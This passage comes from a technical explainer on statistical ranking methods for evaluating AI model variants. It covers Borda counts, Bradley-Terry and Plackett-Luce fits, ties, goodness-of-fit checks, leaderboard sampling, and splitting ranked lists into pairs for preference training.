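where f(t) is the sum of 1 / (1 + e^−(t − s(z))) over all variants z, including x. Every term increases with t, so f does too, and f is the same function for every variant. A variant therefore has a higher strength than another exactly when it has more wins. Wins divided by n is the average Borda score, so the two orders are identical, including any ties.

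This argument holds whether or not the judge behaves as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. In the duplicate example, Borda gives the order A, B, C, so the fitted order is the same, even though B beats A.

Halpern and colleagues trace the result back to Zermelo's paper, which already contains the condition on expected wins. Bradley and Terry, and later Lester Ford, rediscovered the condition, and Henry Daniels restated it in 1969 and Thomas Jech in 1983. All of them assumed that the Bradley-Terry model had generated the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues credit Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, with the version closest to the modern theorem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, then proved the result for preference training, where people comparing answers may want different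 things.

Siththaranjan and colleagues add a penalty on the squares of the strengths, because the fit may have no finite solution without it. The order stays the same because the penalty only adds a multiple of t to f(t), so f is still increasing and the same for every variant.

On complete lists, Borda scores determine the values of the Bradley-Terry strengths as well as their order. The log-likelihood is the sum of each variant's strength times its total wins, minus a term that depends only on the strengths and on how often each pair met. Because every pair meets equally often in complete lists, the data enter only through the win totals. Two sets of lists with the same Borda scores, number of lists and number of variants therefore produce the same strengths. The model's probability for each pair also depends on these totals, not on how the wins were split within each pair. Fang and colleagues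 cite a result that, among all sets of pairwise probabilities that give the required average scores, Bradley-Terry has the greatest total entropy, meaning that it leaves the pairwise outcomes as uncertain as those averages allow.

If a paper ranks five variants by Borda and by Bradley-Terry on the same complete lists, the two orderings are mathematically guaranteed to agree, so their agreement adds no evidence for the ranking. Disagreement would point to an error in the code, a fit that stopped too early, or missing comparisons. The Bradley-Terry strengths are still convenient for predicting win rates, if the predictions are accurate.

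### Comparing fitted with observed win rates

We can find out by comparing the fitted and observed win rates for every pair. The table does this for the duplicate example and for five other lists: A > B > C twice, and B > A > C, B > C > A and A > C > B once each. The win totals are again 7, 6 and 2, so the strengths are the same.

| Pair | Fitted | Observed in the duplicate example | Observed in the other five lists |
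|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 58% | 40% | 60% |
| A over C | 82% | 100% | 80% |
| B over C | 78% | 60% | 80% |

The strengths fit the second set of lists well, and in those lists A beats both rivals by majority. In the duplicate example, every fitted win rate is off by about 18 points, and the model gives A a 58% chance of beating a variant that beat it. A reader who sees only the strengths cannot tell the two cases apart.

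The errors arise because five variants have ten pairwise win rates, but the model has only four free gaps to reproduce them with. Fang and colleagues name a property that the fitted rates must satisfy, strong stochastic transitivity. If x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x must beat z at a rate no lower than the larger of those two. In the duplicate example, B beats A in 60% of lists and A beats C in 100%, so the property requires B to beat C in every list, but B does so in only 60%.

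A mismatch matters more when there are more lists. A beat B in two of the five lists, while the fit predicts 2.9 wins, but a gap of that size in one pair is unremarkable with so few lists. With 500 lists in the same proportions, A would have 200 wins while the fit predicts 288, a gap that would almost never occur by chance. When a large mismatch persists, the team should report the pairwise results alongside the strengths and look for a cause, such as a near copy or two kinds of question with opposite results.

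The split example passes the check. Its fitted strengths are about 0.13 for X, 0 for Y and −0.13 for Z, which give X a 53% chance of beating Y and a 57% chance of beating Z, and Y a 53% chance of beating Z. Each is within two points of the observed rate, which is 55% for all three pairs, even though all twenty lists put Y second and disagree only on whether X or Z comes first. The check can detect pairwise results that don't fit on one scale, but not a division among judges whose combined results do fit. Mixture models can represent such a division by fitting separate strengths to several groups of comparisons, but Fang and colleagues describe these models as very hard to analyse.

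### When variants face different opponents

Take four new variants, S, W, P and Q. S beats W in 90 of 100 comparisons. P is compared only with W and wins 60 of 100. Q is compared only with S and wins 50 of 100. Setting W's strength to zero gives the following fit.

| Variant | Comparisons | Win rate | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 200 | 70% | 2.20 |
| Q | 100 | 50% | 2.20 |
| P | 100 | 60% | 0.41 |
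| W | 200 | 25% | 0 |

P has a higher win rate than Q, but its comparisons were against W, the weakest of the four models. Q won as often as it lost against S, which beats W nine times out of ten, so the fit places Q well above P. The gap of 1.79 implies that Q would beat P in 86% of comparisons, although the two were never compared directly. Fang and colleagues note that counting methods such as Borda ignore this kind of indirect evidence.

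The prediction depends entirely on the assumption that odds multiply. Comparing the fit with the observed rates cannot test this assumption, because the data cover three pairs and the model has three free gaps, so it matches all three rates exactly. Some direct comparisons between P and Q would test it.

Public leaderboards constantly have this problem, because models join and leave at different dates and users can't compare every pair equally often. LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by a Bradley-Terry fit. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites 2024 figures showing that it had collected more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of about 200 per pair. The differences between models are small. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top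 model beat the twentieth in 58% of comparisons at the time of writing, which corresponds to a strength gap of about 0.3.

There is also a theoretical argument for the choice. *Paired comparisons analysis* tests several ranking methods against a list of desirable properties for tournaments in general, including those in which some pairs meet more often than others. Maximum-likelihood Bradley-Terry is among the methods that do best.

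If one scale describes all the pairs, comparing some pairs more often only makes the estimates more precise. If it doesn't, the extra comparisons can also change the ranking. For example, if the win rates stay the same as in the duplicate example, but the judge compares A with B 100 times and each other pair only five times, A has 40 wins over B and 5 over C, 45 in total. The fit must reproduce this total, so it can give A at most 45 expected wins in its 100 comparisons with B. B therefore ranks first, with a fitted 59% against A.

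Arena, as the site is now called, usually samples public models with equal probability but sometimes adjusts the probabilities. It also retires older models, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues makes the rankings less reliable. To correct for unequal sampling, the leaderboard code that LMArena released gives extra weight to models with fewer comparisons. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the weights keep the scores unbiased however the site sets its sampling probabilities. If the weights made every pair count equally, the theorem would apply again and the leaderboard would be in order of average win rate, but weighting can't supply results for pairs of models that were never compared.

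A Bradley-Terry fit is useful when a variant joins the comparison late or when some answers are missing from the lists. A team that asks one judge to rank all its variants on every question doesn't need it.

### Ties and position effects

The simplest treatment of a tie is to give each side half a win, as in the win matrix. Fang and colleagues list two models that give ties a probability of their own, one by Rao and Kupper (1967) and one by Davidson (1970). Davidson's model, which Hariri and colleagues include among their ranking methods, adds one parameter, v. With w(x) and w(y) as before, the three outcomes of a comparison have probabilities in the proportions

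x wins : y wins : tie = w(x) : w(y) : v × √(w(x)w(y)).

If v is 1, two equal variants tie a third of the time, and ties become rarer as the gap widens. Fitting this model makes each variant's wins plus half its ties equal the expected number. With equal numbers of comparisons, the earlier proof still works because the expected share of wins plus half-ties rises with the gap, so the order is the Borda order with ties counted as half. The extra parameter helps the team predict how often two variants will tie, but it doesn't affect which one ranks first.

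A similar extension handles a judge that favours whichever answer it reads first. Sports analysts add a constant to the gap in favour of the home team, and an evaluator can do the same for the first answer in the prompt. The fit then estimates the judge's position bias along with the strengths, as long as each variant sometimes appears first and sometimes second.

### A variant that never loses

If a variant wins every comparison, its estimated strength goes to infinity, because any increase makes its wins more probable and so raises the likelihood. The estimate for a variant that never wins falls without bound, and the untrained model could easily be such a variant.

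A finite fit exists if, for every way of dividing the variants into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Equivalently, if you draw an arrow from each variant to every variant it has beaten, you can follow the arrows from any variant to any other, possibly through several steps. Ford published this general condition in 1957, and *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) states it. According to Conner and Grant's *An extension of Zermelo's model for ranking by paired comparisons* (2000), Zermelo had already shown that the model gives a unique ranking under this condition.

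In the duplicate example, C never beats A, but the strengths are finite because C sometimes beats B and B sometimes beats A. If C had also lost all five comparisons with B, its strength would have no lower limit. The condition also fails if two groups of variants were never compared with each other, because the data don't determine the gap between the groups. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* uses this kind of graph to determine which conclusions the data still support when some strengths are infinite.

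Software may hide the problem by stopping after a set number of rounds and printing a large number. That number depends on when the program stopped, so another program will print a different one. A penalty on large strengths, which Hariri and colleagues use in one version of their fit, gives a finite answer, but the gap then depends partly on the penalty. If D beats E in all 20 of their comparisons and the fit subtracts half the sum of the squared strengths from the log-likelihood, D's fitted chance of beating E is 93%. With a penalty a tenth as large, it is 99%. Both figures are compatible with 20 wins in 20, so a team that reports either should also report the penalty. Borda avoids this problem because an undefeated variant gets m − 1 points per list.

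### Near-certain preferences

The problem begins before a win rate reaches 100%. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) examines how a change in one preference affects the Bradley-Terry prediction for a pair missing from the data. Because odds multiply, the win rates of A over B and B over C determine the win rate of A over C.

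Suppose G beats a weak variant K in 99% of comparisons and H beats K in 98%. The odds are 99 to 1 and 49 to 1, so Bradley-Terry predicts that G beats H with probability 99/(99 + 49), or 67%. If training noise lowers G's rate against K by about one point, to 98.01%, the prediction falls to about 50%. If noise instead raises that rate to 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5% by the paper's own formula, although the paper prints about 96%. When G's rate against K is near 99%, the prediction changes more than twenty times as fast as that rate.

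This happens because almost all the information comes from the rare losses. In 100 comparisons with K, G lost once and H lost twice. One more loss would make G's strength equal to H's, and with no losses G would have no finite strength. The problem is worst when two good variants are compared only through a much weaker one. In their analysis of reward models, Sun and colleagues reach the related conclusion that comparisons should be between items of fairly similar quality. Comparing G and H directly removes most of the problem, and complete lists include that comparison for every question.

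Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for this effect in a trained language model. They built artificial preference data about three animals, in which the first beat the second 99% of the time and was never compared with the third. They varied how often the second beat the third from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on each data set, using three random seeds, and then asked the model 200 times which of two animals it preferred. Its preferences swung from near 0 to near 100% after fairly small changes in the data. For the unseen pair, the formula predicts most of the swing in the first step, with the preference rate rising from 0 to 84% as the second animal's win rate over the third rises from 0 to 5%. Some of the large changes occurred elsewhere, and Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that existing biases in the model or difficulties in optimisation may be the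 reason. The experiment shows that abrupt changes occur, but it is weaker evidence that the formula explains them.

Finally, they claim that models of longer lists are more robust. They measure the share of the range of possible input probabilities where a prediction changes more than M times as fast as an input. For M = 2, this share is 7.4% for Bradley-Terry and below 4.2% for Plackett-Luce on lists of three or more. Bradley-Terry has the larger share for every M above 1. They conclude that collecting longer rankings may make preference models more stable, but at a higher cost per judgement.

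The comparison is less informative than it looks because the two shares concern different predictions. Bradley-Terry predicts the chance that one item beats another, while Plackett-Luce predicts the chance of one complete order. Five items have 120 possible orders, so most orders have small probabilities that cannot change much. A Plackett-Luce model with the same strengths gives G the same chance of beating H as Bradley-Terry does, and the odds multiply in the same way. Longer lists do help in another way, because a list that contains G, H and K compares G with H directly.

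## Plackett-Luce: a strength fitted to whole lists

The Plackett-Luce model gives each variant a strength, as Bradley-Terry does, but fits the strengths to whole lists instead of pairwise wins. It treats a ranked list as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. Because the fit uses each variant's place in the list, the resulting ranking can differ from those of Borda, Copeland and Bradley-Terry even when every list is complete. In the split example, Y ranks first under Plackett-Luce, although X ranks first under the other three rules and no list has Y in first place.

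### A list as a series of choices

As before, w(x) is e raised to the strength s(x); call it the weight of x. The judge chooses first place from all the variants, each with probability proportional to its weight, and then chooses second place from the rest in the same way. If D, E and F have weights 3, 2 and 1, the list D, E, F has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the list F, E, D has probability 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15. In general, the probability of the list x₁, x₂, …, xₘ is the product, over all places k, of

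w(xₖ) / (w(xₖ) + w(xₖ₊₁) + … + w(xₘ)).

Only the ratios between weights matter. In this section the weights add up to 1, so a variant's weight is its probability of coming first. With two variants, the formula reduces to w(x) / (w(x) + w(y)), which is the Bradley-Terry model.

The model assumes that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2019, *Modelling rankings in R*). If a judge is 1.5 times as likely to pick D as E when F is present, the same must hold when F is absent. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed this assumption in 1959 and also suggested building a ranking from repeated choices. The statistician Robin Plackett derived the model in 1975.

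*Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes that, under Luce's assumption, deleting a variant from every list leaves shorter lists that still follow Plackett-Luce with the same weights. An analyst therefore doesn't need to know whether the judge ranked all the variants or only the remaining ones, as *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) points out. For the same reason, the pairs in the lists obey Bradley-Terry with the same strengths, so if the model is correct, Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce fits approach the same answer as lists accumulate, though not equally efficiently.

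*Pareto-Optimal Anytime Algorithms via Bayesian Racing* (Wurth, Stegherr and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent description of the model, in which each competitor's strength receives an independent random error from a Gumbel distribution and sorting the results gives the list. Gumbel errors fall more than two standard deviations above their mean about 4% of the time, but that far below it less than 0.1% of the time. Under this model, a variant should therefore do unusually well now and then, but almost never unusually badly.

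### Fitting the weights

The log-likelihood is the sum, over all lists and all places, of

s(xₖ) − log(w(xₖ) + … + w(xₘ)).

Turner and colleagues list several ways to maximise it. One is an iteration that David Hunter published in 2004, which extends Zermelo's method for Bradley-Terry. A variant wins one choice in every list except those where it comes last. Start with equal weights, and in each round replace w(x) by

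choices x won ÷ the sum, over every choice in which x was available, of 1 / (total weight available).

At the maximum, the number of choices each variant won equals the number that the model expects, given the sets it was chosen from.

In the split example, X wins 11 choices, Y wins 20 and Z wins 9. With all weights at 1, the available models' weights add up to 3 for first place and 2 for second. X was available for all 20 first places and for second place in the 9 lists that Z led, so its divisor is 20/3 + 9/2 = 11.17 and its new weight is 11/11.17 = 0.99. The same calculation gives 1.20 for Y and 0.74 for Z. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.34, 0.41 and 0.25, already close to the final values of 0.34, 0.41 and 0.24.

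A variant that always comes last has no finite strength, just as in Bradley-Terry. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the 2002 season of NASCAR, an American car-racing series, in which four drivers finished last in every race they entered. Hunter left them out. Turner and colleagues' software instead gives every competitor half a win and half a loss against an imaginary opponent, which makes the four drivers' strengths finite but very uncertain.

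### How much each place counts

To see how the model uses positions, start from equal strengths and ask how one list pushes a variant's strength up or down. The slope of the log-likelihood in s(x) is the number of choices x won minus the sum of its probabilities of winning the choices it took part in. With equal strengths, each of j available variants has probability 1/j. A variant in place r was available when there were m variants left, then m − 1, and so on down to m − r + 1. Its slope is therefore

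1 − [1/m + 1/(m − 1) + … + 1/(m − r + 1)].

For last place, this counts the final "choice" from a single variant as a certain win, which adds 1 and subtracts 1.

Moving from place r to place r + 1 adds one more term to the bracket, so the value falls by 1/(m − r). With five variants, the four steps are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The table rescales the values for the five places to run from 4 to 0, like Borda points. The last column shows the same calculation for a judge who picks the worst answer first and works upwards.

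| Place | Borda | Plackett-Luce, best first | Plackett-Luce, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.52 | 2.08 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.88 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.92 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the model holds and the variants are nearly equal, the fitted strengths are roughly proportional to average points on the best-first scale. Dropping from fourth to fifth then lowers a variant's points almost as much as dropping from first to fourth, because the noise is lopsided. Very bad draws are rare under the model, so last place is strong evidence of a low strength. Good draws are common enough that first place is only slightly stronger evidence of a high strength than second.

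When the variants differ in strength, these points are only a guide, because the penalty for losing a choice depends on how strong the available variants were.

### The split example again

With three variants, dropping from first to second place lowers the score by 1/2, and dropping from second to third lowers it by 1, which is equivalent to giving 3, 2 and 0 points for the three places. Y gets 40 points for its twenty second places, X gets 33 for its eleven first places, and Z gets 27. The full fit gives the same order, with weights of 0.41 for Y, 0.34 for X and 0.24 for Z.

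The weights would be identical with 2,000 lists in the same proportions, so this isn't caused by having too few lists. X would overtake Y only if it came first in more than twelve of every twenty lists.

The even split shows the effect of position alone. Suppose ten lists read X, Y, Z and ten read Z, Y, X. Every pair is then level at 10–10, so Borda, Copeland and Bradley-Terry all declare a three-way tie. By symmetry, Plackett-Luce must give X and Z the same weight. Set it to 1 and let Y have weight v. Each list then has probability

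1/(2 + v) × v/(1 + v) = 1 / (v + 3 + 2/v),

which is largest when v is √2. Y therefore gets about 1.41 times the weight of each of the others, purely for always being in the middle.

An earlier section gave another set of twenty lists with the same win matrix as the original example: two X, Y, Z, nine Y, X, Z and nine Z, X, Y. X never comes last in these lists, and its fitted weight is 0.44, against 0.31 for Y and 0.25 for Z. The pairwise rules give the same scores for both sets, but Plackett-Luce ranks a different variant first in each.

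### Reading the lists from the bottom

Suppose the judge works upwards instead, picking the worst answer first and then the worst of those left. The same formula applies to the reversed lists, but a high weight now means that a variant is likely to be picked as worst. In the split example, reversing the lists swaps the roles of X and Z. The weights become 0.41 for Y, 0.34 for Z and 0.24 for X, so the order from best to worst is X, Z, Y. Y drops from first to last, although the lists contain the same judgements.

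In the duplicate example too, the Plackett-Luce winner depends on whether the lists are read from the top or the bottom. Reading from the top gives weights of 0.53 for A, 0.32 for B and 0.15 for C, the same order as Borda and Bradley-Terry. Reading from the bottom gives weights for being worst of 0.68 for C, 0.18 for A and 0.14 for B, so B is the best variant, as it is under Copeland.

The three pairwise rules don't have this problem. Reversing every list turns each win into a loss, which exactly reverses their rankings, so reversing those rankings recovers the originals. For Plackett-Luce, Luce proved that choosing from the top and choosing from the bottom give the same distribution of lists of three or more items only when every order is equally likely. Ragain and Ugander (2018) report in *Choosing to Rank* that a widely used collection of sushi rankings had been distributed with its scale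 described backwards, and researchers who followed the description fitted their models to reversed lists. Reversing the order from a Plackett-Luce fit to those lists does not, in general, give the order from a fit to the correct lists.

### When position is information

Plackett-Luce's use of position is justified if the judge chooses from the top down and Luce's assumption holds at every step. The places then record a series of separate choices, and a method that uses only pairwise totals leaves out how the judge made those choices.

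Johnson, Henderson and Boys (2020), in *On Bayesian inference for the Extended Plackett-Luce model*, call ranking from best to worst "a rather strong assumption". People may find it easier to identify their favourite and least favourite before sorting out the middle. Mollica and Tardella (2018), in *Algorithms and diagnostics for the analysis of preference rankings*, make the same point and fit a model in which the judge fills either the highest or the lowest open place at each step. With five items, the judge can fill the places in 16 different orders.

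It is unclear whether a language-model judge ranks answers by choosing them one at a time. A judge that writes the labels from best to worst produces the first label before the second, but it may have already settled the order by comparing or grading all the answers in its reasoning. Instructing it to choose one answer at a time would make the process match the Plackett-Luce description more closely, although the odds between two answers might still depend on the other answers in the list.

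The model can also describe lists that nobody made by choosing. Johnson and colleagues analyse the finishing orders of Formula 1 races, where the idea of a choice order doesn't apply, and treat the model as a flexible distribution over orders. Whether the model suits such lists depends on whether its lopsided noise is realistic. If quality varies symmetrically around each variant's average, last place should have no more influence than first. If a variant usually answers well but occasionally returns a truncated or garbled answer, the noise is lopsided in the opposite direction, and the worst-first version is more realistic. Last places are then weaker evidence of the variant's typical quality, though the team may care about those failures for their own sake.

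When neither the judge's procedure nor the noise fits the Plackett-Luce model, Y's lead in the split example is an artefact of the formula. A team may still prefer Y because Y never comes last, but it can make that preference explicit by choosing points that penalise last places, rather than presenting Y's lead as an estimate of strength.

Nagpal (2025) shows in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* that Plackett-Luce has the same mathematical form as the Cox model, which medical statisticians use to analyse survival times. Plackett-Luce therefore requires that, of any two items, one has a quality distribution that is better throughout. In the split example, X could be excellent in eleven lists and poor in nine while Y is always middling, so neither distribution is better throughout. For this reason, Nagpal expects the model to misjudge preferences on polarising topics,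 but he doesn't test this on data.

### Checking the fit

The easiest check is to compare each variant's fitted weight with the share of lists in which it comes first. A Plackett-Luce fit doesn't have to reproduce these shares, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit always reproduces total wins. The table also includes last-place shares, which a few lines of code can calculate from the weights.

| Variant | First, observed | First, fitted | Last, observed | Last, fitted |
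|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 55% | 34% | 45% | 30% |
| Y | 0% | 41% | 0% | 24% |
| Z | 45% | 24% | 55% | 46% |

If the fitted weights were correct, the chance of Y never coming first in twenty lists would be about 1 in 40,000. The fit is also poor in the duplicate example, where the fitted shares of first places are 53% for A and 32% for B, but the observed shares are 40% and 60%. Five lists are too few for that difference to mean much, though.

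An even quicker check needs no fitting. Mollica and Tardella (2020), in *New algorithms and goodness-of-fit diagnostics from remarkable properties of ranking models*, prove that under Plackett-Luce, ranking the variants by their probability of coming first gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by their probability of coming last. Y has the fewest first places and also the fewest last places, which contradicts this. Passing the check is only weak evidence that Plackett-Luce fits. In their simulations with 5 to 15 items and 300 to 600 lists, a test based on this property, which also allowed for other choice orders, had consistently low power to detect lists from other models.

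Mollica and Tardella also test Luce's assumption by checking whether the odds between two items stay the same as the judge removes others. In the split example, Y is above Z in 11 of the 20 lists, against a fitted 12.5, which looks acceptable. But in the 11 lists that place X first, Y is always above Z, against a fitted 6.9. The odds between Y and Z therefore depend heavily on whether X is still available. To check whether such gaps are larger than chance would produce, Mollica and Tardella simulate many sets of lists from the fitted model and compare the statistic in those sets with its observed value. *Bayesian mixture of Plackett-Luce models for partially ranked data* (2015) describes a Bayesian version, which also allows for uncertainty in the weights.

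Held-out likelihood tests the model on whole lists. The team fits the model to some of the lists, calculates the average log-probability it gives the rest, and repeats this with different lists held out. A useful baseline gives every order the same probability. In the split example, Plackett-Luce barely beats this baseline even on the lists used to fit it. Its average negative log-likelihood is 1.75 per list, against 1.79 for the baseline, where lower is better. A model that assigned the two observed orders probabilities equal to their frequencies, 55% and 45%, would score 0.69.

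The team should run the same test on the reversed lists. Ragain and Ugander did this with 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi, using five-fold cross-validation. Plackett-Luce had an average negative log-likelihood of 14.24 when fitted from the top and 14.13 when fitted from the bottom, each with a standard error of 0.02. Giving every order equal probability would result in 15.10. Fitting from the bottom described the lists slightly better, although people may not have ranked the sushi from worst to best. Over ten smaller collections of complete rankings, fitting from the top did slightly better, 5.52 against 5.59, but the standard errors were 0.08 and 0.06, so the difference could easily be chance.

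On the sushi data, dropping Luce's assumption improved the score about seven times as much as reversing the lists did. A model in which an item's appeal depends on what else is available scored 13.47. Ragain and Ugander found that their more flexible models predicted first places about as well as Plackett-Luce did, and improved mainly on the places just below. A model that predicts first places well may therefore still fit the lower places poorly.

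Held-out likelihood can't always settle the direction. In the split example, reversing the lists only swaps X and Z, so both directions fit equally well, but they put Y at opposite ends of the ranking. In such cases, or when both directions fit poorly, the ranking depends on an assumption that the data can't support. The Extended Plackett-Luce model also estimates the order in which the judge filled the places. But Johnson and colleagues warn that its item parameters don't translate simply into preferences unless that order is best-first or worst-first, so the model is more useful for diagnosis than for scoring variants.

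A poorly fitting model can also make conclusions look too certain. Wurth and colleagues used several models to decide which optimisation algorithms beat which, then checked the decisions against a much larger pool of recorded runs. Models that estimated each pair separately generally produced no more wrong decisions than their stated probabilities implied. Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce produced more than theirs implied, because one strength per algorithm could not represent all the pairwise results.

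### Short lists and ties

If the judge names only the best three of five answers, the likelihood covers three choices, made from five, four and three answers. If the judge saw only three answers and ranked them all, it covers two choices, made from three and then two answers. Turner and colleagues found that most software packages handle only one of these cases. Entering a top-three list as if the judge had seen only three answers discards the information that the other two answers lost to those three.

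Software also treats ties in different ways. One approach treats a tie as a strict order that the judge couldn't make out, and adds up the probabilities of all the orders the tie allows. Wurth and colleagues instead average the log-likelihoods of those orders, so a tie between two variants counts as half a win for each. If two variants tie for last, the probabilities of their two possible orders add up to 1, so the tie provides no information about their relative strength under the first approach, while averaging pulls their estimated strengths together.

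A tie can also be modeled as an outcome with its own probability. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) extends Davidson's model for pairs by letting the judge choose several answers at once. The probability of choosing a single answer is proportional to its weight. The probability of a tie among t answers is proportional to the t-th root of the product of their weights, multiplied by a tie parameter for that size. When only two answers are left, this reduces to Davidson's model.

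Firth and colleagues point out that when there is no tie, the odds between single winners still satisfy Luce's assumption. Wurth and colleagues avoid the tie parameter because, with it, a pair's overall chance of winning can depend on whether a third competitor ties with either of them. The calculation also gets much slower as ties include more items, although Turner and colleagues expect their software to handle ties of up to four items.

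## Turning ranked lists into pairs

Rank-breaking replaces a ranked list with the pairwise comparisons it implies. The list X, Y, Z becomes X over Y, X over Z and Y over Z. A list of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so five answers yield ten. The analyst then usually pools the pairs from all the lists and fits a Bradley-Terry model as if each pair were an independent judgement. Pairs from the same list are not independent, because a judge who ranks X above Y and Y above Z must also rank X above Z.

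The best-known use of rank-breaking, which splits ranked lists into pairs, is in InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI described in 2022. People ranked K answers to each prompt, and the developers trained the reward model on the resulting pairs (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*). Today the data often start out as pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes training the reward model on pairwise preferences as the standard method. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) says that current RLHF uses rank-breaking, but its only example is InstructGPT, so it is unclear how many developers still collect longer rankings. Models that judge whole lists of answers may make longer rankings more common.

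### What pooled pairs leave out

In the split example, all three pairs have the same 11–9 result. Two very different groups of judges could produce it:

| Order | Two opposed camps | Weak preferences |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 11 | 4 |
| X, Z, Y | 0 | 4 |
| Y, X, Z | 0 | 3 |
| Y, Z, X | 0 | 4 |
| Z, X, Y | 0 | 3 |
| Z, Y, X | 9 | 2 |

The judges in the last column rank almost at random, with a slight lean towards X, while the two camps have firm and opposite views. A team that sees only 55% for every pair might conclude that the variants barely differ, which is true only of the last column. The lists show the difference, because Y is second in all twenty lists from the camps and in only six of the others. If every order were equally likely, the chance of Y being second in all twenty would be about 1 in 3.5 billion.

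The ten pairs from a five-answer list determine the order of all five answers, so splitting ranked lists into pairs loses no information if the data set records which list each pair came from. Pooling the pairs without that record does lose information.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous verdicts on a pair don't reveal how much of the disagreement comes from judges having stable, different preferences. Suppose X beats Y in 55% of verdicts. Every judge may prefer X 55% of the time, or 55% of judges may always prefer X and the rest always Y. Two different judges disagree 49.5% of the time in both cases. Asking the same judge twice distinguishes the cases, because the judge's two verdicts differ 49.5% of the time in the first case and never in the second.

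This test assumes that a judge's two answers are independent once its preferences are fixed. A person who remembers the first answer may repeat it, and so may a language model set to give its most likely output. This would make weak preferences look firm. Saravanan and colleagues also show that forcing a choice hides judges who have no preference, and that letting them abstain reveals how many there are.

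### Hidden types of judge

A team may also want to identify the types of judge in its data, so that it can train or score a model for each. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that pairs can fail to reveal these types, even with unlimited data. They assume that a judge's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, and that judges differ in their weights. Suppose half the judges have one set of weights and half have exactly the opposite set. If the first type prefers an answer with probability p, the second prefers it with probability 1 − p, so each answer in a pair wins 50% of the time overall, as it would if the judges had no preferences.

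Choices among three answers can distinguish these cases. If the first type gives X, Y and Z rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the second type gives the reverse, then under the model's choice formula judges pick Y as the best of the three only 12% of the time. Judges with no preferences would pick it a third of the time.

Chidambaram and colleagues restate a general theorem that Fox and colleagues published in econometrics in 2012. With at least three options per choice, the data determine the full distribution of weights, even if each judge makes one choice and names only a favourite. Besides unlimited judges and the linear reward, the theorem has three conditions:

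- The moments of the distribution are finite and don't grow too fast, which holds for most common distributions.
- The features of the answers vary freely over a range that includes zero.
- The answers that a judge sees are unrelated to the judge's type.

Pairs are also enough if one identified judge compares many varied pairs, but the number of pairs needed grows with the number of features. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reports that two comparisons from the same person are enough if the goal is only to measure how much preferences vary, but that standard estimators fail on anonymous pairs.

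Chidambaram and colleagues tested the theory on simulated users of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice, from either two or three phrases, and an algorithm sorted the users into types while training a model for each type. For the two opposite types, the models predicted preferences with 52% and 55% accuracy after training on pairs, and 58% for both after training on choices among three. Models trained with the users' types known reached 76% and 77%. The improvement is modest, and some of it may arise because a choice among three carries more information than a choice between two.

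*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a model in which a judge's scores for the items follow a joint normal distribution. One can determine how the scores are correlated from best-of-three choices but not from pairs.

Lists of three answers are not always enough, however. In *MoPLEx*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider types of judges that each have their own Plackett-Luce strengths. In their example, one type ranks four answers A, B, C, D, and an equally common type ranks them B, A, D, C. If each judge ranks only three of the answers, the data are the same as if the two types ranked all four A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Only a list of all four shows whether the judges who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

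*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves that lists of m answers cannot guarantee recovery of k such types when m is at most 2k − 1. Lists of five variants therefore cannot guarantee recovery of three or more types. This is compatible with the result of Fox and colleagues, because in their model the same weights govern a judge's choices across many different sets of answers. In a Plackett-Luce mixture, each type has a separate strength for every answer, so rankings of one set give no information about another.

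These theorems show only that some populations are indistinguishable. The proof for pairs uses two types that are exact opposites, and pairs may still be enough to identify types that are not. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) defines a weaker standard, generic identifiability, which allows failures as long as randomly drawn parameters would almost never produce one. But the two camps in the split example have exactly opposite orders, so they resemble the case where pairs fail.

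### Which pairs are safe to keep

Suppose now that there is only one type of judge and that the rankings follow Plackett-Luce. The pairs the analyst keeps determine whether a pairwise fit is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the true strengths as lists accumulate. If models D, E and F have weights 3, 2 and 1, for example, D should beat F three times for every loss.

| Comparisons kept | D's wins over F per loss |
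|---|---|
| All pairs from complete lists | 3.0 |
| The best answer against each of the others | 3.0 |
| The best answer against the worst | 5.0 |
| Each answer against the next one down | 2.3 |
| The other answers against the worst, when the judge names only the worst | 3.9 |

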